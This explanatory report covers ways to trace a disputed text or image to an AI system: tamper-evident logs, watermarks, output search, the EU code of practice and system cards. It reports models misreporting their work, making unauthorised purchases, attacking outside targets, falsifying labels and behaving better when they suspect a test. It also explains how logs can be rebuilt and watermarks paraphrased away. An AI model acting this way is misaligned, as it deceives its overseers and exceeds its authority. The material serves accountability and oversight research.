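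The log is append-only, so the software adds entries at the end and never edits old ones. Ojewale and colleagues built a small Python library to show that the design is practical. It attaches to common tools for training and running models, stores each event as one line of a text file, and provides commands that let a compliance officer record a decision without touching the code. They describe the extra work as modest but report no measurements of speed or storage.

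The library's records of individual requests offer little evidence in a dispute about one output. They contain the time taken, short codes computed from the request and the reply, and optionally a brief preview of the text. The bank could establish which chatbot the customer used but might not be able to read the advice. Ojewale and colleagues chose this design partly for privacy, and they prefer metadata to raw text. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers store complete inputs and outputs by default for an initial period. Full text is better evidence of what the AI contributed, but it exposes far more about users.

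Ojewale and colleagues also acknowledge that a log shows the order of events but not whether one caused another, and that a busy system may produce millions of entries. Nian and colleagues add that the event types cover the stages of a model's life cycle but not what an agent does while it runs, such as retries and delegated tasks. The bank's investigators would get a good history of the chatbot but need another log for an agent's actions.

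### How a hash chain exposes a change

An append-only rule is of limited value if an administrator can edit the file. Ojewale and colleagues therefore make their log tamper-evident, meaning a checker can detect later changes, though the design may not prevent them. Their method uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, and even a tiny change gives a very different one. With a good modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that have the same code.

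In a hash chain, the code for each entry depends on the entry and on the code before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function, h(i) is the code for entry number i, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Suppose the flood report's log has three entries, and someone later changes "96 words" to "396 words" in the second entry to make the employee's contribution look larger. The four-character codes below are made up; SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64-character codes.

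| Entry | Text after the change | Code stored in the log | Code the checker computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI drafted section 3 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Employee changed 396 words | b940 | e35d |
| 3 | Engineer approved section 3 | 2af8 | 61c7 |

The first code matches, but the second does not because the text of entry 2 has changed, and the third does not because it depends on the second. The checker can tell that the mismatches start at entry 2, but cannot tell what its original text was.

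However, someone with full control of the log can replace b940 with e35d and 2af8 with 61c7. All three codes then match, and the altered log passes the check. An ordinary computer can easily recompute even a million codes. The change can be detected only if someone outside the owner's control kept the original final code, 2af8.

### One entry in a million

Checking a hash chain from the start requires every entry, which is a problem if an auditor needs only one and the rest are confidential. A Merkle tree solves this. The software hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until only one hash, the root, is left.

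With four entries A, B, C and D, the root is

H( H(H(A), H(B)), H(H(C), H(D)) )

To prove that C belongs to the log, the log's owner supplies C and two codes: H(D), and the combined code for A and B. The auditor hashes C, combines that hash with H(D), combines the result with the code for A and B, and checks the final code against the root. Doubling the log adds one code to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 codes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The auditor never sees the text of the other entries.

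According to *Right to History* (2026), the method underlies Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs that protects billions of certificates websites use to prove their identity. But the auditor needs a trustworthy copy of the root. If the log's owner supplies both the entry and the root, the proof shows only that the two are consistent.

### Missing and false entries

Tamper-evident logging protects entries only from the moment the software writes them. It doesn't help with events that never reached the log, and it protects false entries as well as true ones. A tamper-evident log can therefore be incomplete or wrong, even though vendors sometimes present it as a reliable account of what happened.

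Logs can lose entries without any dishonesty. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when two processes wrote to one log at the same time, 9.66% of the records disappeared without an error message, and that the loss rose to 31.32% with eight processes. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, crashed a database that held a hash-chained log of permissions for AI agents. The database was set to confirm each record shortly before saving it to disk. Over five runs, the crashes erased seven permissions that agents had already received, but every chain still passed verification because the lost entries were the newest and the rest of the chain was intact. These results show that a hash chain alone cannot confirm that nobody has truncated a log, although Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain can do so.

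Shaw's main system avoids the problem by saving the record before it gives the agent permission. If it cannot save the record, it gives no answer. The tests covered 155,946 requests over 70 runs, nearly all with a deliberate fault such as a crash or a full disk. The log contained every permission that reached an agent. It also contained 287 decisions that never reached the agent and 4,548 that came too late for it to use, so an entry reading "allowed" does not establish that the agent acted.

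This kind of completeness adds substantial overhead, while hashing adds little. The prototype of Bindschaedler and colleagues took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. In Shaw's system, saving the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision under light load, and one customer could typically make 58.5 decisions per second before delays grew too long. The test ran on a laptop, so the rate would differ on other hardware. The laptop's rate would be enough for many office uses, but perhaps not for a large company with thousands of agents writing to one log.

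False entries are a more serious problem because the software that runs an agent usually writes the log as well. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, call this software the harness. They modified one harness so that in 14 runs it left the model's reply out of its record, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The harness's hash chain passed verification all 28 times. They also found that none of the 16 widely available agent frameworks they examined keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework itself.

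They also found a case that nobody had staged. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, rejects a reply if the model tries to use several tools at once, and it records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, this or a similar rejection left gaps in 19 records. Of the 365 unaltered records in the whole study, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. A reader could not have picked out the 33 because each looked complete.

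Careful reading did not reliably reveal altered records either. Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 records and asked AI models and people to identify the altered ones. One model identified 49% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Another identified 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, identified 37%.

### Time-stamps and second records

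The simplest protection against a rebuilt log is to send its latest code to someone outside the owner's control. The recipient could be a time-stamping authority, which signs the code together with the date, or a public transparency log. Bindschaedler and colleagues send theirs to a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company runs. They argue that this suits disputes between organisations that never agreed on whom to trust, but accept that a hash chain on storage nobody can overwrite is enough for a firm that only wants to check its own staff. They project that sending a code to the blockchain after every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network, or $6,885 on the main Ethereum network.

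If the flood report's final code, 2af8, had gone to a time-stamping authority in March, the altered log would fail the comparison in November. The owner can still rewrite anything added since the last time-stamp, which in Shaw's tests was up to several hundred entries. A time-stamp also doesn't show that an entry is true. If the employee had logged a false statement at 10:14, the authority would confirm only that the statement existed by the time it signed the code.

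If another organisation holds a copy of the log, the owner cannot quietly delete or change entries already copied, but the copy repeats every omission and error in the original. A separate record written by someone else is much more useful. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a firm whose agent keeps a signed, hash-chained log. The log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway, which handles all outgoing messages, lists four. The comparison reveals the fourth email but does not establish that the agent sent it, because a person may have used the same account.

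Dai and colleagues tested this approach by using a recorder outside the harness to capture the traffic between harness and model, and the agent's actions on its surroundings. Comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 alterations, far more than any reader caught, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. But the researchers controlled the outside recorder, and a deployer that runs both the agent and the recorder could falsify both records. Zhao treats a mail gateway run by another team in the same firm as independent. That may satisfy the firm's own auditor, but the town council might reasonably want a record from outside the firm.

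### Counting what is missing

Sequence numbers reveal some gaps without a second record to compare against. If a log goes from entry 40 to entry 42, entry 41 is missing. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for investigating groups of agents, numbers events separately at five points, including requests to the model, tool use and messages between agents. Sequence numbers do not reveal a gap if the missing entries are the last ones, if the owner renumbers the rest, or if an action never passes through a point that assigns a number.

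In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) simulated losses from the logs of real agent sessions to measure how much these weaknesses matter. A 95% interval calculated from the numbering contained the true count of actions in 94.4% of trials when records disappeared one at a time, 0.2% when one action in twenty bypassed the numbered channel, and 0% when records disappeared in blocks of 12.

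If an investigator has two or more incomplete logs, their overlap gives another estimate. Suppose that one log has 60 actions, another has 50, and 30 appear in both. The second log caught half of the actions in the first, so if the logs miss actions independently, it probably caught about half of all actions. The estimated total is

60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100

The two logs together contain 80 different actions, which leaves about 20 that neither recorded. Biologists use the same method, capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations.

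Theodoro tested a version of the method on a live system while repeatedly shutting down parts of the logging. The 95% interval contained the true total in 269 of 277 runs. Another 23 runs had failed integrity checks, and counting them as failures makes the result 269 of 300, just under the study's 90% target. The method needed a record of the final state of the files and databases that the agent had worked on. With only the two activity logs, which tended to miss the same actions, the interval contained the true total in 10 of the 277 runs.

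The estimate can also be badly wrong without any warning. In a simulation where the activity logs were a fifth more likely to lose actions that left no trace in the final state, the interval contained the true number only 18.7% of the time, yet it was almost as narrow as before. Investigators therefore need to know how the logs fail before they rely on the estimate. Even a good estimate would show only that about 20 actions are missing, not whether drafting section 3 was one of them.

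Zhao shows that this makes some claims much harder to support than to disprove. One authentic log entry could disprove the employee's statement that no AI helped with the flood report. To support that statement with logs, the firm would need complete records of every AI tool the employee could have used, including any on a private phone.

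## How a finished output is matched to its maker's records

Investigators often have an output but no matching log. Suppose someone in the flood-report town posts an anonymous leaflet online, with 300 words against a new flood wall and a picture of the high street under water. If an AI company's system produced either part, an investigator might trace it to that company through signed metadata in the file, a watermark in the words or pixels, a fingerprint that the company stored, or a search of the company's past outputs. Which of these methods still work depends largely on what people did to the leaflet before the investigator saw it.

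| Method | Copying | Cropping or quoting a part | Paraphrase | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Survives in an exact copy of the file, but not in pasted text or a screenshot | Usually fails, unless the editing software signs a new entry | Fails | Fails |
| Watermark | Survives | Weakens as a text gets shorter; image watermarks may survive | Weakens with each changed word | Fails, unless the AI that translates adds its own mark |
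| Fingerprint (images and sound) | Survives, often even after compression | Survives small crops | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Search of stored outputs (text) | Survives | Works best with 50 tokens or more | Usually survives one round | Fails if the search compares words |

Tokens are the words and pieces of words that language models work with. In English, 200 tokens make roughly 150 words.

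### Signed metadata

When an image generator adds Content Credentials to a picture, it writes a short record of the picture's origin, computes a hash of the content and signs both with the company's secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and if someone has since changed the picture, the hash no longer matches. Nobody can forge the signature without the secret key, so a valid signature is probably the most reliable evidence of the four.

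It is also the easiest to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, format changes, resizing and screenshots among the things that can strip or break it. The leaflet's text could carry a signature only in a PDF or similar file.

A valid signature shows that a file passed through a tool, but it doesn't show that the tool created the content. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* notes that people use Claude to convert files, and that the converted file can carry a Claude mark even if its content came from elsewhere.

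### Watermarks in text

A text watermark is a pattern in the choice of words, so it survives copying and pasting. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a language model writes one word at a time, and often two words would do equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey" in a sentence about the weather. Normally the software picks between them using a random number. With a watermark, it derives that number from a secret key and the preceding few words, and anyone with the key can later check whether the word choices match it. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024.

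The arithmetic is easier to follow in a simpler scheme from 2023. At each position, the key divides the possible next words into a green half and a red half, and the model favours green. A person who writes without the key will pick green about half the time. In 200 words that gives about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of

√(200 × ½ × ½) ≈ 7

If the leaflet had 130 green words in 200, the chance of a human text scoring that high would be less than 1 in 50,000. Suppose an editor then replaces a random quarter of the words, and each word's colour depends on the three words before it. The check works at a given position only if all four words are original, which has a probability of 0.75⁴, or about 32%. Everywhere else, a word is as likely to be green as not. The expected count drops from 130 to about 110, and roughly one human text in ten would score as high.

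OpenAI's watermark may work differently, but it showed a similar weakness in tests. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages when the target is to wrongly flag at most 1% of unmarked text. After a quarter of the words are changed, it catches 17%.

The watermark also depends on the model having a choice of words. It cannot mark a sentence that has only one correct ending, and it marks computer code only weakly, so a leaflet full of river levels would carry a weaker mark than one full of opinions. If Claude corrects only the grammar of a human text, its changes may be too few to detect, although Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that proofreading alone can trigger a match. Claude chooses every word of a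 translation, so a report that an engineer wrote in Dutch and Claude translated into English would carry a mark much like that of a report Claude had invented.

### Why an exact hash fails

A fingerprint, unlike a watermark, leaves the output unchanged. An ordinary hash makes a poor fingerprint because even a small edit to the text produces a different code. This sensitivity exposes changes in a hash chain, but it makes the hash useless for finding an altered copy. Suppose the maker's records list the sentence "The river rose two metres overnight." under the code 5d02, and the same sentence without its full stop has the code c81b (both codes are invented). An investigator who looks up c81b will find nothing, and will not be able to tell that the records contain a nearly identical sentence.

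For pictures, engineers use perceptual hashes, which give similar codes to similar images. One simple version shrinks the picture to a grid of 8 by 8 grey squares and records whether each square is lighter or darker than average, which gives a code of 64 ones and zeros. Compressing the file might change two or three of them, whereas an unrelated picture would typically differ in about half. A large crop would probably prevent a match because it moves everything into different squares, though more elaborate versions cope better.

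### Searching past outputs

With text, a provider can store the outputs themselves and look for the one most like the disputed passage. Someone might change the sentence about the river to "Overnight the river rose by two metres." The original has six words, the new version has seven, and all six of the original words appear in both. A common measure of overlap doubles the number of shared words and divides by the total:

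2 × 6 ÷ (6 + 7) ≈ 0.92

An exact hash would treat the two sentences as unrelated, but this score is close to the maximum of 1.

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, tested such a search at scale. In one version, software turns every stored output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same with the disputed text. The search then finds the stored output whose numbers point most nearly in the same direction:

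score = max over i of (y′ · yᵢ) ÷ (|y′| |yᵢ|)

Here y′ is the disputed text and yᵢ is stored output number i. An unchanged copy scores 1. The provider reports a match if the score is above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more paraphrases but also wrongly matches more human writing. A second version used BM25, a standard search-engine method that ranks texts by the words they share, and it worked better than comparing meanings.

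The researchers wrote a paraphrasing program, DIPPER, that rewords whole paragraphs and can reorder their content. When DIPPER paraphrased answers from the language model GPT-2 at its heaviest setting, detection of a green-and-red watermark fell from 100% to 55.8%, but the BM25 search of 3,000 stored answers still found 97.8% of the paraphrases. With 15 million stored outputs, the search found 97.3% of paraphrases in a collection based on books and 80.4% in one based on Wikipedia. All these figures were measured with detection thresholds that wrongly match 1% of human texts.

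The Wikipedia figure was 90.0% when the store held only one million outputs. A bigger store contains more text that resembles human writing by chance, so the provider has to set a stricter threshold. Krishna and colleagues note that a popular service may handle millions of requests a day, so even their largest store might represent only a few days of use. Passage length also mattered a great deal. The search found less than a quarter of paraphrases when passages were only 20 tokens long, and its success rate levelled off at around 50 tokens.

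Later evidence was less favourable. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, cites an experiment in which five rounds of paraphrasing reduced the accuracy of such searches by 75%. According to the survey, it is unclear whether the search failed to recognise the same meaning in new words or whether the meaning had changed. If the meaning had changed, a failed match might be correct.

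Only the provider can run the search, because only the provider has the stored outputs. If the leaflet's author used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer, there is no central store to search.

### What the EU code asks of providers

The European Commission's code of practice from June 2026 combines these methods, on the ground that no single one is good enough for most content. Its signatories commit to the following:

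- **Images, sound, video, and text inside a file such as a PDF:** signed, time-stamped metadata and an imperceptible watermark.
- **Free-form text longer than 200 tokens,** such as a chat reply: a watermark only, since this text cannot carry metadata.
- **Shorter free-form text:** no watermark.

A provider can use a different technique, or only one, if it can prove to the authorities that the result is at least as good. One technique is also enough for some closed products whose output cannot leave the device.

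The metadata has to record whether an AI generated or manipulated the content. Most other details are optional. The code encourages providers to add the name of the AI system, the company's name and the time of generation, and says they "may" add the model's identifier and version number. For edited content, it encourages a note of the AI's changes, such as removing an object. If the flood picture's metadata leaves out the version, an investigator could prove which company's tool made it and still not know which system card applies.

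Signatories must also offer a tool that detects their marks. The tool must be free, except that some smaller providers may charge for heavy use. If the public may see the content, the public must have access to the tool. However, because text watermarks are less reliable, a provider may restrict the detection of these to verified experts, including regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations.

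Some smaller rules could matter in a dispute. On request, the tool must supply its result as a signed file with the time of the check and a hash of the content, so that someone can prove months later which text they tested. The provider must delete the submitted text straight after the check, so anyone who may need this proof will need to keep an exact copy. If a provider replaces its tool, the new one must still detect older marks. A provider that closes down without a replacement must give the tool to the authorities.

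Under the code, fingerprinting and logging of outputs are optional additions and are not sufficient on their own. A signatory that uses them must limit them to output data, give users control over what is logged and for how long, and delete the logs once they have served their purpose. The code also rules out any reading that would create a "general commitment to log, monitor, or retain prompts". Even if an investigator found the leaflet's text in such a log, the log would not contain the author's prompt. An author who expected scrutiny could also have used the logging controls to keep the text out of the log.

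### The argument over optional details

WITNESS, a human-rights group, objected to the optional details when it commented on the code's second draft, arguing that the draft treated two kinds of information as one. It wanted the code to require information that describes a system, meaning the tools, models, operations and their sequence. It said information that leads back to a person, a source file or identifying circumstances should be protected by default and appear only where it is strictly necessary or the user has chosen to include it.

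The final code is closer to WITNESS's position on privacy than the second draft was. According to WITNESS, the second draft's measure on signed metadata had no privacy wording. The final measure encourages richer metadata only "without including privacy-sensitive or business-sensitive information", but the details about systems are still optional.

There are reasons to leave them that way. WITNESS itself says that people disagree about what counts as personal data in signed metadata, and the two categories can overlap. A record that someone used an unusual tool at 02:14 and then removed a face from a photograph describes operations, but it could help identify the photographer. Companies may also object to the burden. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, writes that more regulatory complexity could hurt Europe's competitiveness while the technology is still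 developing, and that overlapping labels could confuse the public.

These reasons are much better arguments against including a full history of operations than against including a model name and version number. The provider is already signing the metadata, so adding the name and version would take little work, and they would rarely reveal anything about the user. WITNESS seems right on this narrower point.

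Privacy concerns are stronger for stored outputs. Krishna and colleagues warn that a public search tool would give anyone yes-or-no answers about whether a text matches a reply to any user. Someone who suspected that a colleague had used a chatbot to write a resignation letter could check guesses at its wording for a match. Storage was a smaller obstacle, at least in 2023, when they estimated that ChatGPT's outputs would need about 5 terabytes a month. A provider would still have to build the search tool, secure it and keep it running.

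### Who signed, and what they mark

By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the code's section for providers, according to the European Commission. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. These companies may still differ in where they mark text and whom they allow to check it.

Anthropic watermarks text from supported Claude models worldwide, including text that customers generate through other companies' cloud services. The mark may be unreliable with some older models if a developer changes the settings that control how the model picks words. Anyone can check a file for Claude's signed metadata, but only eligible organisations can use the text detector, which is in private preview. The watermark contains nothing about the user, their organisation or the chat, so a match would lead an investigator to Anthropic, but they would need other records to find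 the conversation.

OpenAI began adding Google's SynthID watermark to its images in May 2026, alongside signed metadata, and extended the watermark to audio in July. It began watermarking text in October. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, reports that the text watermark, textGrain, covers eligible output from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the EU, while companies that build on OpenAI's models can opt in anywhere. A ChatGPT user in Brussels could therefore get a watermarked reply while a user in Boston gets a similar reply without the watermark. OpenAI, in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations and says that researchers will get access to the detector first. OpenAI's public checker accepts images, audio files and PDFs.

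Google lets people check images, video and audio for its watermark in Gemini, Search and Chrome, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one reply corrected an earlier answer and confirmed that text from the Gemini API, which lets other software use Google's models, also carries the watermark.

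A resident could therefore test the leaflet's picture with at least two companies' tools in a few minutes. To test the 300 words, they would probably need help from a journalist or researcher with access to the detectors, and would have to ask each company separately. The code commits signatories to making their detection tools work together by February 2027, which should make the search easier.

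### How much a match is worth

Suppose a newspaper checks 10,000 documents with one provider's text detector. The detector wrongly flags 1% of the documents that did not come from the provider's AI. It catches 80% of those that did, or 17% if someone has changed a quarter of the words. These rates are based on OpenAI's reported figures, but the shares of AI-made documents are invented.

| Documents from the provider's AI | Edited? | Correct matches | False matches | Matches that are correct | AI-made share of documents with no match |
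|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (2%) | No | 160 | 98 | 62% | 0.4% |
| 200 (2%) | Yes | 34 | 98 | 26% | 1.7% |
| 5,000 (50%) | No | 4,000 | 50 | 99% | 17% |
| 5,000 (50%) | Yes | 850 | 50 | 94% | 46% |

When only 2% of the documents are AI-made, the other 9,800 produce 98 false matches, and more than a third of all matches are wrong even if nobody has edited anything. The general formula is

P(AI | match) = p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

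where p is the share of documents that came from the AI, d is the detection rate and f is the false-match rate. A detector with a 1% false-match rate can thus be wrong far more often than 1% of the time when it reports a match. Krishna and colleagues regard even 1% as probably too high for practical use. Cutting it to 0.1% would make 94% of the matches correct in the first row if the detector still caught 80%, but a stricter threshold usually means that it catches less.

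The right value of p depends on what else the investigator knows. If the leaflet's author has already admitted to using this provider's chatbot for other leaflets, 2% is far too low, and a match would be quite convincing. A teacher who runs 300 honest essays through the detector has no such reason for suspicion and should expect about three false matches. Even when a match is correct, the chatbot may only have translated or heavily edited a person's writing.

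A negative result is usually even weaker evidence. In the last row of the table, half of all the documents came from the AI, and so did 46% of those without a match, so the newspaper learns almost nothing from the lack of a match. In the second row, 98% of all the documents did not come from the provider's AI, and the figure rises only to 98.3% among those without a match.

The table also omits many ways AI text can go undetected. The detector finds only its own provider's mark, so a leaflet with no detected mark could still have come from another company's chatbot, an open-weight model, or a version the provider released before it began marking. OpenAI's image checker gives an inconclusive result when it finds no signal. An author who wants to hide the AI's part in a text can also rewrite it or have a second, unmarked model paraphrase it, and the detector would then give the same result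 as for text a person wrote alone.

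## What system cards and transparency reports can show about one output

Once a watermark or signed file has led an investigator to one company, the easiest records to get are that company's published documents, which anyone can download. They contain hundreds of test results for the company's models but nothing about the leaflet on the flood wall, so the investigator has to infer what a model did on one occasion from how it behaved in tests.

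### From model cards to system cards

A model card describes a single AI model. Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues proposed the format in 2019, and NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024) lists its usual contents: intended and unintended uses, performance for different groups and settings, the data used to train and test the model, and ethical caveats. In 2022 Meta argued that model cards were not enough, because products often combine several models. The same image classifier might help flag harmful posts in one system and recommend posts in another. Meta proposed system cards, which describe how the models in a product work together on a task.

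Some early system cards came closer to explaining individual outputs than today's do. According to NTIA, such a card could show step by step how a system turned an actual input into a ranking or a prediction. Current cards from the large AI companies mostly report the results of tests done before release.

The titles of these documents no longer reliably indicate their contents. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of several dozen model cards, describes them as simple, structured overviews. Anthropic and OpenAI publish book-length "system cards". "Transparency report" is an even looser term, which can mean a yearly account of how a platform removes posts or a document that accompanies a new model.

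A card may also cover the model but not the product someone used. NTIA found in March 2024 that Google had published a card for its language model PaLM 2 but none for Bard, the chat service that ran on it. Someone with a disputed Bard answer could read about PaLM 2 but not about whatever Google had added to it for Bard.

### What two current cards contain

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, has more than 200 pages. It covers catastrophic risks, hacking ability, harmful requests, the safety of AI agents, alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend), the model's possible welfare, and general capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed two days later, with similar tests and longer sections on health advice and on how easily OpenAI can monitor the model's reasoning.

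Most of this is irrelevant to a dispute about who wrote a report, but some findings could help an investigator decide what to check.

| Subject | What the provider reports | Possible use in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The knowledge of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 ends in June 2026 | Asking how a later fact got into the text |
| Type of output | Claude produces only text | Doubting a claim that Claude itself made a photograph |
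| Honesty about its work | In a coding test, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol misreported what it had done four times as often as Astra | Deciding whether to trust an AI's statement that it ran a check |
| Use of existing work | When the answer to a coding task was lying in the project's files, Mythos 5.1 used it without telling the user 70.1% of the time | Looking for an earlier source of code that an AI supplied |

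The dates are probably the most useful part of these documents. The employee in the flood-report case had a finished draft in March 2026, and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, so an ordinary customer cannot have used that model to write it. The knowledge cutoff is weaker evidence. If a text mentions a flood in August 2026, Fable 5.1 could still have written it, because the user might have pasted in a news story or let the model search the web.

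### The argument from card to output

Suppose section 3 of the flood report gives a wrong river level. The town's resident finds a system card in which the provider reports that the model sometimes misreads files, and concludes that the AI caused the error. The argument needs four things to be true:

1. The log identifies the model that wrote section 3.
2. The card describes that version of the model.
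3. The firm used the system as the provider tested it, without changes that matter.
4. The behaviour in the tests also occurs when the model drafts reports from spreadsheets.

Each can fail, and the resident may have no way of telling.

### Which model wrote the reply

The model name shown on the screen does not always identify the model that answered. Anthropic runs Fable 5.1 with classifiers, programs that screen conversations for dangerous content and can pass them to a less capable model. In its tests, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 as the substitute for blocked hacking requests and Claude Opus 5 for biology and AI research. With these substitutes, the system scored slightly worse on several measures of behaviour than Fable 5.1 alone. If a log stored the model the user chose instead of the one that replied, the resident would look up the wrong card.

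One system card covers both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The two have identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. Readers therefore have to note which of the two Anthropic used in each test.

Even a provider with full access to its own records can credit an output to the wrong model. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The next day, it corrected a small error by removing a quotation that it had attributed to Mythos Preview but that came from Claude Opus 4.6. An outsider trying to attribute a paragraph without transcripts has much less evidence to go on.

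### Which version the provider tested

Developers save copies of a model, called snapshots, during training. Anthropic reports results for the final snapshots unless it notes otherwise, but its study of the model's internal workings used only data from an early snapshot. OpenAI's Astra card includes results from Apollo Research, an outside testing group that had a "near-final" version for three days. These differences may be harmless, but a reader who wants to apply a finding to a customer's output needs to know about them.

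A model can also change after release while keeping the same name. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. Two cards could therefore give different but correct scores for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the firm's log records only "GPT-5.6 Sol", the resident cannot tell which score applies. A build number or date in the log would help if OpenAI also published which build it tested.

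Companies also change the cards after publishing them. On 22 September OpenAI replaced the scores on Astra's card for HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had set up the earlier runs wrongly. The change log at the top of the card gives the date and reason but not the old scores. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says the company may update its cards as it improves or revises a model, but the index shows only one date for each card. Anyone who expects a dispute should save a copy of the card along with the output.

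### Instructions, tools and settings

A company that builds on a model adds its own instructions, which can change the model's behaviour a great deal. OpenAI tested this by placing models in simulated workplaces with email, web browsing and sales software, and counting harmful outcomes such as unauthorised purchases. It then repeated the tests with a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when the model must stop and ask the user.

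| Share of tests with this outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome, without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any harmful outcome, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction, without the policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transaction, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |

The policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths, so the card gives very different rates with and without it. If an employee denies approving a purchase made by the firm's agent, the firm's stored instructions show whether the agent had the policy, and therefore which rate is closer. OpenAI includes the policy by default for its own users, but a business that writes its own instructions may have left it out.

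A single sentence in the instructions can change how a model behaves. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets or took similar steps in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled out internet access.

Instructions can also make a model less truthful. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to assert things it recognised as false when a system prompt called for them and it judged the harm to be low. One example was the claim that the moon landing was a hoax. So if the flood report's assistant wrote a false sentence, the firm's report template may be the cause. The card is a good reason to ask for the template, but it doesn't show what the template contains.

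Added tools cause a similar mismatch. Anthropic's main test of factual accuracy asks questions that the model must answer from memory, without web search or documents. The firm's assistant had a spreadsheet of gauge readings, so the model's score on that test has little bearing on a wrong river level. A closer measure is "input hallucination", which covers misrepresenting the contents of files. Mythos 5.1 did this significantly less than earlier models. But Anthropic cautions that such scores are useful mainly for comparing models and are often hard to interpret in absolute terms, so the resident cannot use them to estimate the chance that the AI miscopied a number.

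### Tests unlike real use

Providers often choose test cases because they are hard. OpenAI, for example, measures factual errors on conversations that users had flagged as containing mistakes, and it expects the error rates to be much higher than in normal use. Quoting such a rate as the chance of an error in the flood report would be unfair to the firm.

In other respects the tests may be too easy or may miss the relevant situation. In Anthropic's automated audit, one AI model probes another's behaviour in about 4,100 sessions, based on some 2,100 largely handwritten scenarios. Anthropic lists several gaps in this audit: most sessions are in English, few are long, and simulated events may not unfold as real ones would. A report that an engineer drafted with Claude in Dutch over two weeks would fall into at least two of these gaps.

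Some models also reason about whether they are in a test. Apollo Research found such reasoning in 41.1% of Astra's samples at one high reasoning-length setting and in 50.6% at the maximum. A model that believes it is in a test may behave better than it would for a customer. Apollo therefore regarded the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests as weak evidence about the model either way.

To test its models in conditions closer to real use, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept the earlier conversation in each, and had Sol and Astra write the next turn. A monitoring system flagged 73 of Sol's turns (0.135%) and 34 of Astra's (0.063%) for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking. These rates are a far better guide to everyday coding than deliberately difficult tests. But the tasks came from OpenAI's own engineers, the tools were simulated, and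 OpenAI presents the rates more as a signal about use inside the company than as a measure of safety elsewhere.

### From a rate to a single output

Even if all four assumptions hold, a card gives only a rate. In one case that could be quite informative. Apollo gave models a simulated research task that involved labelling data. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. Suppose a laboratory sets exactly this task, finds falsified labels, and knows that one of these two models did the work but not which. The evidence favours Sol by a factor of

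0.36 ÷ 0.0017 ≈ 212

If both models were equally likely beforehand, the probability that Sol did the work is now 212 ÷ 213, or more than 99%.

That calculation requires knowledge that a laboratory will rarely have. The laboratory has to use the same task, and the wording of the prompt matters. When Apollo's prompts explained the harm that false labels would cause, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. The laboratory also has to know that no person made the labels. If a research assistant might have made them, the laboratory would need the rate at which research assistants falsify labels, which the card doesn't give.

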